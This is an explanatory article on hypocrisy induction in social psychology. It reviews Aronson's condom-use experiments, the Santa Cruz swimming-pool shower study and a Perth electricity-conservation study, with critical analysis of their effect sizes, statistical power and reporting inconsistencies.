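# Hypocrisy induction: changing behavior by confronting people with lapses from values they advocate

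## What is hypocrisy induction?

Hypocrisy induction is a procedure from social psychology for getting people to do what they already think is right. People speak up for a behavior they believe in, such as using condoms or saving water, and recall times when they did not practice it. Many then act more in line with what they said. Elliot Aronson, a social psychologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, developed the method with his graduate students, and they published the first experiment in 1991. Researchers also call it induced hypocrisy. *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019), which pools the results of 38 studies, describes it as "a sequential, two-step, cognitive dissonance procedure."

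Hypocrisy induction is meant for cases in which people already agree with a message but don't act on it. Campaigns for water conservation or safe sex try to persuade people, most of whom already agree. Bickman (1972), in *Environmental Attitudes and Actions*, interviewed 500 people about responsibility for removing litter. According to Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues, in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation*, 94 percent of them favored removing it, but only 2 percent picked up litter that the experimenter had deliberately left outside. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since one concerns a general opinion and the other a single act, and some people may not have noticed the litter. Still, persuading the other 6 percent would leave most of the litter on the ground.

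Aronson met the same gap during the AIDS epidemic. In *Elliot Aronson on Hypocrisy* (Aronson, 2016), he recalls that students at his university had a healthy fear of AIDS and that almost all college students believed condoms could prevent it, yet only 17 percent of the sexually active students used them regularly. Most found condoms unromantic and a nuisance. They thought condoms were essential for other people, but told themselves that none of their own friends could be infected. More information about AIDS could not do much to change this, so Aronson turned to a theory about what people do when two things they know conflict.

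### Cognitive dissonance and induced compliance

Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in a 1957 book. Two pieces of knowledge are dissonant when the opposite of one would follow from the other. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962) gives the example of a person who stands unprotected in the rain and does not get wet. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that such a mismatch causes. Festinger compared it to hunger because it pushes people to relieve it. They can do so by changing an opinion, changing their behavior, or distorting their view of the facts. Dissonance can last a long time when the opinion or behavior behind it is hard to change.

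The amount of discomfort depends on what else the person knows. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated it as a function of D / (D + C), where D is the sum of everything that conflicts with an act and C is the sum of everything that supports it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone tells a lie for which D is 4 and C is 1. The ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If a payment adds 5 to C, the ratio falls to 4/10, or 0.4. A good excuse should therefore reduce the pressure to change one's mind.

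Festinger and Carlsmith tested this on students at Stanford University. Each student spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the session had been enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked them to rate the tasks from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20 to lie, and +1.35 among those paid $1. With only a dollar to justify the lie, the last group had come to believe more of what they said. Each group had only 20 students, after the experimenters dropped 11 others who were suspicious or would not play their part.

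This is the origin of induced compliance, the procedure in which people argue, by apparent free choice, for a view they do not hold. Later versions mostly replaced the payment with a reminder that the person was free to refuse. For decades researchers thought this sense of choice was necessary, but the evidence has since gone against this. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers, Van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the procedure with almost 5,000 students in 19 countries. Some students wrote an essay in favor of higher tuition fees after a reminder that they could decline, others were simply told to write it, and a third group wrote about something neutral. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching chapter to which Vaidis contributed, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues report that students who argued for higher fees moved about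 one point toward that position on a nine-point scale, whether or not they had been given a choice, and that those who wrote the neutral essay changed less.

Researchers disagree about how much the replication weakens dissonance theory. Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that the effect of the essay tends to support the theory's core hypothesis, while Vaidis said the results cast doubt on whether induced compliance provides robust evidence for dissonance at all. Students may instead have persuaded themselves while looking for arguments. Critics of the replication pointed out that students who felt freer changed their attitudes more, and the replication team answered that this explanation was made after the fact. Buttlar and colleagues name induced hypocrisy as one of the promising alternatives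 for future work, but evidence for the procedure has to come from its own experiments.

Induced compliance is useless to a water office trying to promote conservation, whatever its value as a test of dissonance theory. It works by having people defend a position they oppose, and Dickerson and colleagues note that water conservation is something "everybody already believes in, even though not everyone practices," so there is no opinion to change. On Festinger's definition, arguing for saving water is consistent with believing in it, so the argument alone creates no dissonance.

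### Aronson's proposal

Aronson's solution came from a revision of dissonance theory that he had proposed in the 1960s. He argued that the theory makes its clearest predictions when the conflict involves a person's view of themselves. Most people think of themselves as good, moral and competent, so they are troubled when they do something that a good, moral or competent person would not do. On this reading, the student who was paid a dollar is troubled less by the clash between "the task was dull" and "I said it was fun" than by having misled a stranger for almost nothing while thinking of himself as a decent person.

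If that is where the discomfort comes from, people can feel it without arguing against their own view. It is enough that they urge others to do something they do not do themselves, because most people think of themselves as having integrity. Aronson calls the wish to see oneself that way a very powerful desire that cuts across age, class and nationality. Hypocrisy also changes how people can reduce the discomfort. In the lying experiment, the student could not take back the lie but could revise a private opinion of the peg task. People who have publicly told others to save water already believe what they said, and they cannot change the showers they have taken. The most direct way left to reduce the discomfort is to use less water in future showers.

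Instead of changing their behavior, people can forget their lapses or find reasons why those lapses do not count. Aronson thinks people are so good at this that they see hypocrisy much more easily in others than in themselves. The procedure therefore needs a step that brings the lapses to mind. The five experiments in *Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect* test a newer account of the motive than Aronson's, in which what matters is having strayed from a social norm.

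### The two steps

In the advocacy step, people commit themselves to a standard or have their attention drawn to it. In the reminder step, they recall their own failures to meet it. Dickerson and colleagues used both steps beside a swimming pool in Santa Cruz during a drought. A student who said she was from the campus water conservation office stopped swimmers on their way to the showers. For the reminder step, she asked a few survey questions, including whether the swimmer always made her showers as short as possible or sometimes took longer than necessary. For the advocacy step, she asked the swimmer to print her name in thick black marker on a flyer urging others to take shorter showers, which ended "IF I CAN DO IT, SO CAN YOU!" The encounter took moments, and the student never mentioned the gap between the swimmer's answers and the flyer.

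Dickerson and colleagues call the two steps commitment and mindfulness. Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, call them normative salience and transgression salience. The order also varies: at the pool the survey came before the flyer, while other researchers put advocacy first. In some versions the participant advocates nothing. *Consistent or inconsistent?* describes one in which people hear a scientific expert state that human behavior causes global warming, then recall occasions when they failed to act on it.

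### The four-condition design

If people took shorter showers after going through both steps, an experimenter would not know whether the cause was the flyer, the questions, or a week of campus publicity. Researchers usually address this with a 2 × 2 design, which crosses two factors, each either present or absent, and they randomly assign people to the four resulting conditions.

| Condition | Advocacy step | Reminder step | What a comparison with the two-step group can rule out |
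|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps (hypocrisy) | yes | yes | – |
| Advocacy only | yes | no | that speaking up for the standard is enough by itself |
| Reminder only | no | yes | that thinking about past lapses is enough by itself |
| Neither | no | no | that people would have behaved this way in any case |

If the hypocrisy account is right, the group that went through both steps should change more than each of the other three. Beating only the group that did neither is weak evidence, because it doesn't show which step caused the change. Even beating all three leaves another explanation, since each step might help a little for its own reasons, and people who get both would then do best without feeling like hypocrites. If the flyer alone took 20 seconds off a shower and the questions alone took off 30, simple addition would give 50 for the two together. Statisticians therefore look for an interaction,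 meaning that the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. If the hypocrisy account is right, the combined effect should be clearly larger than that sum.

In practice the conditions are less distinct than they appear in the table. Every swimmer in the pool study had first said yes when asked whether she favored water conservation, so the reminder-only group had also, in a small way, endorsed the standard. Someone who signs a flyer that says "if I can do it" may also think of her own long showers without being reminded. Dickerson and colleagues raised both points. In the first condom experiment, all the participants wrote a speech in favor of condoms. Those in the advocacy conditions then delivered it to a video camera, while the others only rehearsed the arguments. The "neither step" group in that study had therefore still worked on arguments for condoms, and comparisons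 between experiments have to allow for that.

### Intention, behavior and effect size

Researchers measure the result by behavioral intention, which is what people say they will do, and by observed behavior, which is what someone else sees them do. Aronson, Fried and Stone (1991), in *Overcoming denial and increasing the intention to use condoms*, relied on intention because researchers could not observe students' condom use. At the pool, a second student stood in the communal shower room with a waterproof stopwatch and timed each swimmer's shower without her knowledge.

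People do not always do what they intend to do. *ERPs Reveal Disengagement Processes Related to Condom Use Embarrassment*, a study of young adults whose condom use does not match their intentions, cites earlier reviews in which intention accounts for only 30 percent of the variance in behavior (the differences between people in what they do). That corresponds to a respectable correlation of about 0.55. Stated intentions are also harder to trust in hypocrisy induction studies, because people who have just admitted a lapse to an experimenter have an obvious reason to say they will do better, whether or not they mean it. Measuring behavior covertly, for example with a hidden stopwatch, avoids this problem. Priolo and colleagues analyze intention and behavior separately.

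To compare showers in seconds with intentions on a rating scale, researchers convert each result into an effect size. The commonest one, d, is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them (the standard deviation). Swimmers who went through both steps showered for an average of 220.5 seconds, and those who went through neither for 301.8, a difference of 81.3 seconds. The standard deviations were 100.62 and 142.32. With 20 people in each group, the combined spread is the square root of the average of their squares:

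√((100.62² + 142.32²) / 2) ≈ 123.2 seconds

So d is 81.3 / 123.2, or about 0.66. By the usual rule of thumb in psychology, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If shower times followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a d of 0.66 would mean the average swimmer in the two-step group took a shorter shower than about three quarters of the swimmers who did neither step. By comparison, the effect of choice in the 2024 replication of induced compliance was below 0.05, too small to matter.

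An effect size (d) from a small study is imprecise. With two groups of 20, a d of 0.66 has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval from just above zero to about 1.3, so the data are consistent with both a negligible effect and a very large one. Estimating the size of the effect therefore requires combining many experiments.

### What it is often confused with

Despite its name, hypocrisy induction does not involve accusing anyone of hypocrisy. In Medical Xpress' *Researcher Finds Teaching Moments in Hypocrisy* (2008), Jeff Stone, who ran the first condom experiment with Aronson, says that the aim is not to humiliate anyone and that it is key to keep the reminder of people's lapses private. He says the procedure works best when people advocate in public and then discover, on their own or with some prompting, that they do not do what they recommend. Stone is speaking from his experience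 with the procedure. The four-condition design does not test his claim, because nobody calls the participant a hypocrite in any of the conditions.

Public commitment is closer to hypocrisy induction, since it includes the advocacy but not the reminder of past lapses. It can be effective alone. Dickerson and colleagues report that in studies by Michael Pallak and his colleagues in the 1970s, people who publicly committed to saving energy used less of it for six months or more. A commitment gives people a statement to live up to. Hypocrisy induction also reminds them that they have already fallen short of it, and an experiment needs an advocacy-only condition to separate the effect of the reminder from that of the commitment.

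Psychologists also study moral hypocrisy, the wish to appear moral while avoiding, where possible, the sacrifices that being moral requires. In those experiments, people can benefit from acting against what they say, and researchers test when they will do it. Hypocrisy induction rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that people mean what they say and dislike finding that they have not lived by it. Reviews of hypocrisy induction exclude studies of moral hypocrisy.

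## Did it make students more likely to use condoms?

In the two published condom experiments, students who went through both steps said they would use condoms more often. In the second experiment, they also bought more condoms at the end of the session. Neither experiment showed that the students went on to use more condoms. The 1991 researchers got too few replies three months later to compare the groups. The 1994 researchers telephoned their participants after 90 days and found no significant difference in reported condom use.

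### What students intended

Aronson and colleagues divided 80 university students, 40 men and 40 women, equally among the four conditions. All 80 wrote their speeches from the same list of facts, so it is unlikely that one group did better because it knew more about AIDS. Those who then spoke to the camera believed high school students would see the tape in an AIDS prevention program. For the reminder step, students had to describe fully the situations in which they had failed to use condoms.

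Accounts differ on whether students were reminded of their lapses before or after the speech. The paper's own abstract puts the reminder first, but Fointiat (2008), in *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy*, says students in both condom experiments recorded the speech and then listed their lapses. The order could matter because students who write about their lapses first know while speaking that they don't follow their own advice, whereas students who speak first find this out afterwards.

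After the two steps, the students marked on a line from "not enough" to "enough" how often they had used condoms in the past and how often they meant to use them in future. This meant they were judging themselves more than counting occasions. The researchers measured intended improvement by subtracting the past mark from the future mark. It was largest among students who had gone through both steps.

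A psychology student at Michigan State University, who repeated the experiment for a 1994 master's thesis, pointed out a weakness in that measure. The 1991 researchers asked about past condom use only after the speech and the reminder, and the answers varied widely between conditions. Suppose one student puts her past use at 60 on a line from 0 to 100 and her future use at 80, an improvement of 20. Another, who has just described her lapses in detail, puts her past use at 40 and also puts her future use at 80. Her improvement is 40, although the two students intend to do the same thing.

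The reminder may have lowered students' estimates of their past condom use, but that does not explain the whole result, because the reminder-only group did not show the same large improvement. The two steps together may still have made students judge their past more harshly than the reminder alone did. A record of each student's condom use from before the session would have settled this, but the researchers had none.

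The paper also reports that the procedure reduced denial. The researchers did not measure denial directly, as the Michigan State student noted, so the claim presumably rests on what students admitted about their past. A student who admits to more lapses may have stopped fooling herself, or she may be judging herself too harshly because she has just spent several minutes thinking about the worst examples.

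### What students bought

In the second experiment, reported in *Inducing hypocrisy as a means of encouraging young adults to use condoms*, Stone, Aronson and colleagues (1994) put 72 heterosexual students, 32 men and 40 women, through the same four conditions, then gave them a chance to buy condoms at a discount. The researchers could count purchases without relying on students' memories of their past behavior, which avoided the problem with the 1991 measure.

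More students bought condoms in the two-step group than in any of the other three, and they also bought more condoms on average. Dickerson and colleagues, who had seen the manuscript before publication, report that 83 percent of the two-step group bought condoms. That would match 15 buyers out of 18 if the researchers split the 72 students evenly among the four groups.

With only 18 students, the percentage is imprecise: the 95 percent confidence interval for 15 out of 18 runs from about 61 to 94 percent. By an exact test, a second group of 18 would differ from this one at the usual 5 percent level only if 8 or fewer of its members (44 percent or less) bought condoms. If 9 did, the difference would not be significant, even though a gap between 83 and 50 percent would matter a good deal to a health service. An experiment of this size can therefore detect only large effects, and it tends to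 exaggerate those it detects, because only large differences reach significance.

Intentions followed the same pattern as purchases. Self-reported behavior, collected by telephone 90 days later, did not, but that comparison was also weak. Even if all 72 students had answered, a comparison between two groups of 18 would have had a four in five chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was nearly one standard deviation. The study could easily have missed a moderate lasting effect, though there may also have been none.

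### From buying to using

Buying condoms is harder than promising to use them. In a study by Dahl, Gorn and Weinberg, described in UBC Reports, 66 percent of the men and 59 percent of the women who had bought condoms had felt at least some embarrassment, most of all in front of the cashier. Weinberg said that students therefore buy condoms less often and in smaller packs. A student who buys condoms in a laboratory has overcome some of that reluctance. But the experimenters had also made buying easier by offering condoms at a low price at the end of a session about them.

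Other researchers have treated similar acts as signs of intention. In *Can Self-affirmation Encourage HIV-Prevention*, a study of sex workers in Senegal, the interviewer invited each woman to take as many free condoms from a bowl as she would use, then counted how many remained after she had left. The paper classes the result as a behavioral measure of intended condom use. The purchases in the 1994 experiment were still only a sign of intention, though probably a better one than a rating scale.

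Dissonance theory gives a reason to expect the effect to fade, because the discomfort should push people to act only until they have relieved it. A student who has told teenagers to use condoms, and then remembered not using them, can feel better within minutes by buying a few, since buying them fits what she said. If that relieves her discomfort, she no longer has that reason to behave differently three weeks later. On this reading, the experimenters measured purchases when the pressure to buy was strongest, and buying may have relieved some of that pressure. The 1994 results don't test this, since every student had the chance to buy.

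The student may also want to use condoms and still not manage it. In 1992 the psychologists Fisher and Fisher proposed that people need three things to protect themselves from HIV: knowledge of how infection happens, motivation to prevent it, and the practical skills to raise the subject with a partner and use protection. In their view, none of these is enough alone. Most college students in the early 1990s already had the knowledge, and hypocrisy induction works on motivation, but neither of its steps teaches the skills.

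### Attempts to repeat the result

The Michigan State thesis is the most detailed test of whether the procedure changes sexual behavior itself. The researcher used the list of facts from the 1991 experiment and asked half the students to give their speech to a video camera, which had no film in it. She then asked some of them to write about a time they had not practiced safe sex, and gave them a list of common reasons to choose from. To avoid the 1991 problem, she measured each student's sexual behavior before the two steps and again about a month later. Based on the size of the 1991 effect, she planned for 180 participants, and 171 completed both sessions.

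She found that students in the two-step group did not reduce their risky behavior more than the others did, whether she compared average scores or counted who had improved. Across all four groups, about half the students had the same risk score a month later, 27 percent had a lower one and 23 percent a higher one. There was a near-significant trend in the wrong direction, with students who had spoken to the camera tending to take slightly more risks afterwards and those who had only memorized a speech slightly fewer.

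Lack of effort by the students does not seem to explain the failure. The experimenters rated how seriously each student took the videotaping, and the average was 4.6 out of 5. When the researcher informally questioned 20 to 25 participants afterwards, they appeared to have believed the story about the educational video. With 171 students, she had roughly a three in four chance of detecting an effect of the size she had planned for.

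The experiment had other problems that could have hidden a real effect, starting with the sample. About 27 percent of the participants had never had sexual intercourse, and 41 of the 125 who had said they had used condoms every time in the past year. So 87 of the 171 students, about half, had few or no recent lapses in condom use to recall. Some may have recalled older occasions or other risks, but the reminder step cannot do much for people with no lapses to recall. Students who were not having sex also had no sexual risk to reduce. The researcher found no difference in results between students who had and had not been sexually active in the past year, but splitting the sample this way left some of the groups very small.

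Assignment to conditions was also only partly random. The reminder step was randomized, but whether students spoke to the camera depended on which version of the study they had signed up for, one worth three course credits or one worth four. Students who wanted the extra credit may have differed from the others in ways that affected their behavior, which makes the trend in the wrong direction hard to interpret.

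The outcome measure also differed from the one in the earlier experiments. The researcher combined seven questions about the past month into a single score, covering condom use, number of partners and careless choice of partners. A student who began to use condoms more often but also met a new partner could get much the same score as before. Most of the students were in their first year and took part in October, and the researcher suspected that they would have more sexual contacts as the term went on regardless of the experiment. A month may also be too short for a change in occasional behavior to show. She did not check whether the procedure had made anyone uncomfortable.

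The first questionnaire is another possible explanation. Before any speech, every student answered questions about their attitudes toward AIDS prevention and then about their own sexual behavior. This resembles a mild version of the whole procedure, so it could have produced some dissonance in all four groups. But then risk should have fallen in all of them, and it did not.

The thesis also examined denial, which Aronson had blamed for students' indifference to the danger. Students took a test of psychological defenses and rated how likely various events were to happen to them compared with their classmates. Neither measure was associated with greater sexual risk. Students did underestimate their own danger, and only 10 of the 171 thought they were more likely than average to get AIDS. But those who took more risks rated their own chance of getting it higher, with a correlation of 0.27, so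 they had some awareness of the danger. This counts against the idea that denial keeps students from using condoms. It has less bearing on hypocrisy induction, which targets people's tendency to overlook their own lapses, because someone can recognize a risk and still avoid thinking about the times they took it.

Two decades later, an undergraduate came closer to separating motivation from condom use. Benson (2015), in *Hypocrisy Induction to Increase College Students' Condom Use*, ran the procedure with students at Bates College in Maine, once in person and once online, and followed up a month later. In both studies, students who went through hypocrisy induction were significantly more motivated to practice safe sex than the control group, but their condom use did not increase. The difference in motivation suggests that the procedure's effect on motivation can outlast the session. Both motivation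 and condom use were self-reported, so students might have exaggerated to please the researcher, yet they did not report using more condoms.

More favorable evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned 150 sexually active undergraduates to a motivational session, a cognitive session or a control group. The motivational session did the most to reduce denial and raise the intention to use condoms immediately afterwards, and to reduce risky sexual behavior two months later. But the trial had no advocacy-only or reminder-only group, so it cannot show whether combining advocacy with reminders contributed to the result. At most it suggests that a short motivational session can change what students report doing weeks later.

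Published replications of the condom experiments are hard to find. In Fointiat's 2008 list of behaviors on which researchers had tried hypocrisy induction, her examples for AIDS prevention were the 1991 and 1994 experiments. Stone and colleagues offered condoms again in a 1997 experiment, alongside a chance to donate to homeless people, but they were studying how people get rid of the discomfort. The two attempts that followed students for a month and found no change in sexual behavior were a master's thesis and an undergraduate honors thesis, while the experiments with positive results appeared in journals. The theses' writers may never have submitted them to journals, but either way, someone who read only the journal articles would get too favorable a picture.

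### Two people decide

Condom use may also be an unusually hard test for the procedure, because one person's resolve is not always enough. In *The Gender Dimension of Condom Use*, Trott (2015) studied accounts that 42 college students wrote for the reminder step of a safe-sex program based on hypocrisy induction. Each student described an occasion when they had not used a condom and explained why. Men and women mostly gave the same reasons: they were in a committed relationship, they were certain their partner had no infection, or they were using another form of contraception. Being in a rush with no condom available was also common.

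Men and women differed in how they described who had made the decision. Several women, but no men, gave their partner's preferences as the only reason. Women were also much more likely to write "we" or "us" when describing the choice. The sample was small and more than three quarters female, so the fact that no men blamed their partners is not strong evidence. Still, the finding matters for the procedure because people who do not feel responsible for a lapse have less reason to feel like hypocrites when they remember it. A woman who does feel like a hypocrite, and buys condoms as a result, still has to persuade a partner who would rather not use them.

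Trott concludes that programs of this kind may be misdirected for women if they target only condom use and leave out negotiation with a partner. Including negotiation would change the procedure's content but not its form. Students would urge teenagers to insist on condoms, then recall times when they themselves had said nothing.

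## Did it save water and energy?

Swimmers at the Santa Cruz pool who went through both steps ran the shower for about 81 seconds less than swimmers who went through neither, a saving of 27 percent. Swimmers who went through only one step also used less water on average, and an experiment with 80 people was too small to reliably separate them from the two-step group, so it does not show that both steps were needed. In two similar Australian studies of households, researchers told people how much electricity or water they were using and reminded them that they had said they ought to save it, but did not ask them to advocate anything. Some households used less, though it is doubtful how much the reminder contributed.

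### The experiment at the pool

Showers were easier to study than condom use because a swimmer can take a shorter shower without anyone else's agreement, and an observer can time it. Dickerson and colleagues recruited 80 women as they left the pool, 20 for each of the four conditions. They chose swimmers because swimmers reliably shower and shampoo afterwards to remove the chlorine, and they excluded the few who only rinsed.

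The university was already campaigning to save water because of the drought. A large sign in the shower room told people to take shorter showers and to turn off the water while soaping. Swimmers who went through neither step saw it too, so the experiment measured what the two steps added to a publicity campaign. Signs alone had not worked well when Aronson and O'Leary tested prominent ones about shorter showers in 1983. Some people used less water, but others sabotaged the signs and took inordinately long showers.

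The researchers kept the student who timed the showers from knowing which condition a swimmer was in. One student waited at the doorway to the changing rooms, while the student who would do the timing sunbathed about 30 feet away. When a swimmer agreed to help with a water conservation project, the first student scratched her knee as a signal. The second student memorized the swimmer's appearance, slipped into the shower room by a back door and began to shower. She left before the first student brought out the flyer or the survey. The shower room had 13 showerheads and no stalls, and several other women were usually there, so she did not stand out. She kept her own water running the whole time to avoid setting an example of saving water.

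She started her stopwatch when the swimmer turned on the shower, stopped it whenever the swimmer turned off the water, and restarted it if the water came back on. The results therefore show how long the water ran, which is close to what a water office would want to know.

The survey served to remind swimmers of their own lapses. Besides the question about short showers, it asked whether the swimmer always turned off the water while soaping, how long an average person needs to shower without wasting water, and how long her own showers at the pool usually took. Every swimmer who answered the survey admitted that she sometimes lingered and did not always turn off the water, whereas about half the students in the Michigan State condom experiment had few or no recent lapses to recall.

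### What the shower times support

The averages and standard deviations in this table come from the paper. The last column is a subtraction.

| Condition | Average shower (seconds) | Standard deviation | Seconds saved compared with neither step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 301.8 | 142.32 | – |
| Reminder only | 248.3 | 146.07 | 53.5 |
| Advocacy only | 241.1 | 104.05 | 60.7 |
| Both steps | 220.5 | 100.62 | 81.3 |

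The averages fall in the order that the hypocrisy account predicts, but the standard deviations are large. In the group that did neither step, showers of three minutes and of seven would both have been ordinary. Dickerson and colleagues first ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than would be expected from the variation between individuals. They found no significant overall effect of advocacy or of the reminder, and no significant interaction between them.

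They then compared the two-step group with the group that did neither step, as they had planned in advance, and found a significant difference (F = 4.23, p < .05). F measures the gap between the averages relative to the variation within the groups. With samples of this size it has to reach about 4 to be significant, so the result only just passed. The advocacy-only and reminder-only groups did not differ significantly from each other or from either of the other two groups.

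The paper's abstract reports that swimmers who went through only one step "did not take shorter showers than control subjects." Their showers were in fact 54 and 61 seconds shorter on average in the two single-step groups, but the experiment was too small to exclude chance as the reason. The 81-second saving from combining the steps was statistically significant, but that does not make it reliably larger than the other two. Testing whether the combination works better than a single step requires comparing those groups directly, and the differences there were only 20.6 and 27.8 seconds.

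Expressed as effect sizes, calculated here from the published averages and standard deviations, the pattern is clearer:

| Comparison | Difference (seconds) | d |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps against neither | 81.3 | 0.66 |
| Advocacy only against neither | 60.7 | 0.49 |
| Reminder only against neither | 53.5 | 0.37 |
| Both steps against reminder only | 27.8 | 0.22 |
| Both steps against advocacy only | 20.6 | 0.20 |

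With 20 people in each group, an experiment has less than a one in ten chance of detecting a true difference of d = 0.2. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, for a four in five chance of detection at the 5 percent level, is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level takes about 390 people in each group (2 × 7.84 / 0.04). Dickerson and colleagues had 20 in each group, too few to show whether a second step adds anything unless its added effect was very large.

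The same averages go against the stricter prediction that the two steps together should do more than the sum of their separate effects, but the estimate is very uncertain. The single steps saved 53.5 and 60.7 seconds, which add up to 114.2. Together they saved 81.3, or 33 seconds less than the sum. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 144 seconds less than the sum to 78 seconds more, so the data are compatible with a strong interaction in either direction. There may also be a limit to how much time anyone can save, since a swimmer still has to wash the chlorine out of her hair. If the flyer alone had already brought some showers close to that limit, the survey questions could not shorten them much further, whatever the swimmer felt.

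Dickerson and colleagues give the advocacy-only average as 241.1 seconds in their table but 247.7 in their text. The figure in the text is probably right, because recalculating the overall test with it gives the F of 1.48 that they report, whereas 241.1 gives about 1.54. Using 247.7 raises the two-step group's advantage over the advocacy-only group from d = 0.20 to about 0.27 and lowers the number of people needed to detect it to about 220 in each group, but it does not change the conclusion.

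Dickerson and colleagues had expected the two-step group to do clearly better than the others. When it did not, they suggested that either step alone may make people feel mildly hypocritical, so that all three groups felt some dissonance and the two-step group felt the most. The explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and it makes the theory harder to test because it would fit any result in which the two-step group came first, however narrowly. They also conceded that they could not rule out priming, in which the steps only bring people's existing views to mind.

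### Turning off the water

The observer also noted whether each swimmer turned off the shower while applying soap, shampoo or conditioner. In each of the three groups that went through at least one step, 14 of the 20 swimmers did, compared with 7 in the group that went through neither. Combining the steps therefore had no advantage over either step alone on this measure.

Dickerson and colleagues report a significant difference between the two-step group and the group that did neither step (p < .027), using a chi-square test without a correction for small samples. Fisher's exact test, which needs no such correction, gives about .056 for the same counts, just above the usual .05 threshold. The evidence is stronger when the three treated groups are combined, since 42 of their 60 swimmers turned off the water, compared with 7 of 20 in the untreated group. But that comparison only shows that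 the treatments as a whole worked better than no treatment.

Each single step led more swimmers to turn off the water while soaping but did not significantly shorten showers. Dickerson and colleagues suggested that turning off the water is a vivid and unambiguous way to show commitment, so mildly motivated people do it first, and only those who feel more strongly also hurry. A simpler possibility is that swimmers just remembered what they had read or heard a minute earlier, since both the flyer and the survey mentioned turning off the water while soaping.

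The two measures also overlap. The stopwatch stopped whenever the water did, so a swimmer who turned off the shower to use shampoo recorded a shorter time even if she spent just as long in the room. This probably accounts for some of the saving in all three treated groups, but it would explain why the two-step group was a little faster than the other two only if its members kept the water off for longer.

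Popular accounts of the study tend to miss these distinctions. Some say that swimmers who went through both steps took significantly shorter showers than those who went through one, which Dickerson and colleagues did not find. Stanford SPARQ's *Revealing Hypocrisy Boosts Water Conservation*, a summary for practitioners, correctly gives the times as 3 minutes 41 seconds for both steps, about 4 minutes for one and 5 minutes for neither. But it leaves out that the differences between one step and both could easily be due to chance. It also gives the lesson as "Discovering they are hypocrites prompts people to turn off the tap," though swimmers who went through only one step turned off the tap just as often as those who went through both.

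Stanford SPARQ adds that the method works only when people already care about the topic. That follows from the theory, but the pool study could not test it because all 80 swimmers said they favored water conservation. The study also could not show what happened to their water use afterwards, because the observer timed only one shower per swimmer, minutes after the conversation.

### Electricity in Perth

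Seven years before Aronson's team published the first condom experiment, Kantola, Syme and Campbell (1984) reported an attempt to use inconsistency to save electricity. *Cognitive Dissonance and Energy Conservation* studied households in Perth, Western Australia, that had ducted air conditioning and used more energy than average for their size. The study drew on dissonance research. People whose behavior conflicts with an attitude usually change the attitude, but dissonance researchers had argued that if the attitude is central to them and they cannot explain the behavior away, they may instead reaffirm the attitude through what they do next. In a 1980 experiment by Sherman and Gorkin, people who supported women's rights but failed a logic problem about sex roles later showed stronger support for women in their responses about affirmative hiring.

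Kantola and colleagues expected householders to reaffirm their belief in saving electricity by using less of it. Interviewers first questioned 272 people, 97 percent of whom agreed that it was their personal duty as citizens to save as much electricity as possible. The researchers then selected 203 high-consuming households, measured their use for two weeks, and put one of four letters in each mailbox. To make the groups comparable, they matched households on income, past consumption, dishwasher ownership and how strongly the respondent had agreed with the statement about duty, then assigned them at random.

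All four letters thanked the respondent for the interview and included a postcard for requesting more information. The control group got nothing else. A second group also received a pamphlet of tips on saving electricity. A third received the tips and a notice that the household was a high consumer of electricity. The dissonance group received the tips, the notice, and a few lines reminding the respondent that they had called saving electricity a duty.

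This resembles hypocrisy induction but differs in two ways. The respondents had stated a standard privately, to an interviewer, and had not urged anyone else to follow it. The letter also told them they used too much, instead of asking them to recall their own lapses.

After dropping households with visitors or absences of more than three days, and those they could not reach again, the researchers had 118 left. Summaries that give the study's size as 272 households are counting the first interviews. The researchers read the meters for two consecutive two-week periods and adjusted each group's average for its electricity use over the previous year:

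| Group | Households | First two weeks (kWh) | Second two weeks (kWh) | All four weeks (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 297 | 432 | 729 |
| Tips | 30 | 285 | 382 | 667 |
| Tips and notice of high use | 32 | 289 | 416 | 705 |
| Tips, notice and reminder of duty | 31 | 256 | 383 | 640 |

In the first two weeks, the dissonance group used 14 percent less electricity than the control group and 11 percent less than the group that got the same letter without the reminder of duty. The second comparison isolates the effect of the reminder. Telling people only that they were high consumers did little, since that group used slightly more electricity than the group that received just the tips.

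In the second two weeks, the dissonance group lost its advantage over the tips group, using 383 kilowatt-hours to the tips group's 382. Its advantage over the control group fell only from 14 to 11 percent. The weather was hotter, with an average maximum of 30.1 °C instead of 26.5 °C, and the tips may have been more useful then because they were mostly about air conditioners. That would explain why the tips group caught up even if the effect on the dissonance group did not fade, but the figures are not enough to tell whether it did.

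The paper is inconsistent about which of these differences were statistically significant. In the abstract, the dissonance group used significantly less electricity than all three other groups in the first two weeks, and significantly less than the control group in the second two. In the results section, it differed significantly only from the control group, for the first two weeks and for the four weeks as a whole. The paper's table lists approximate standard errors, a measure of how much the figures would vary from sample to sample, of 13 kilowatt-hours for the first period and 19 for the second. Calculations using these match the results section if they apply to each group's average, as is usual, and the abstract if they apply to the differences between groups. On the more cautious reading, the study shows that the full letter worked better than a thank-you note, but it is unclear whether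 the reminder of duty was responsible.

It is also a concern that 85 of the 203 households (42 percent) dropped out. About half of the control group left, compared with somewhat under 40 percent of the dissonance and feedback groups. The researchers adjusted for differences in the factors they had used to match households, but they could not adjust for differences they did not measure.

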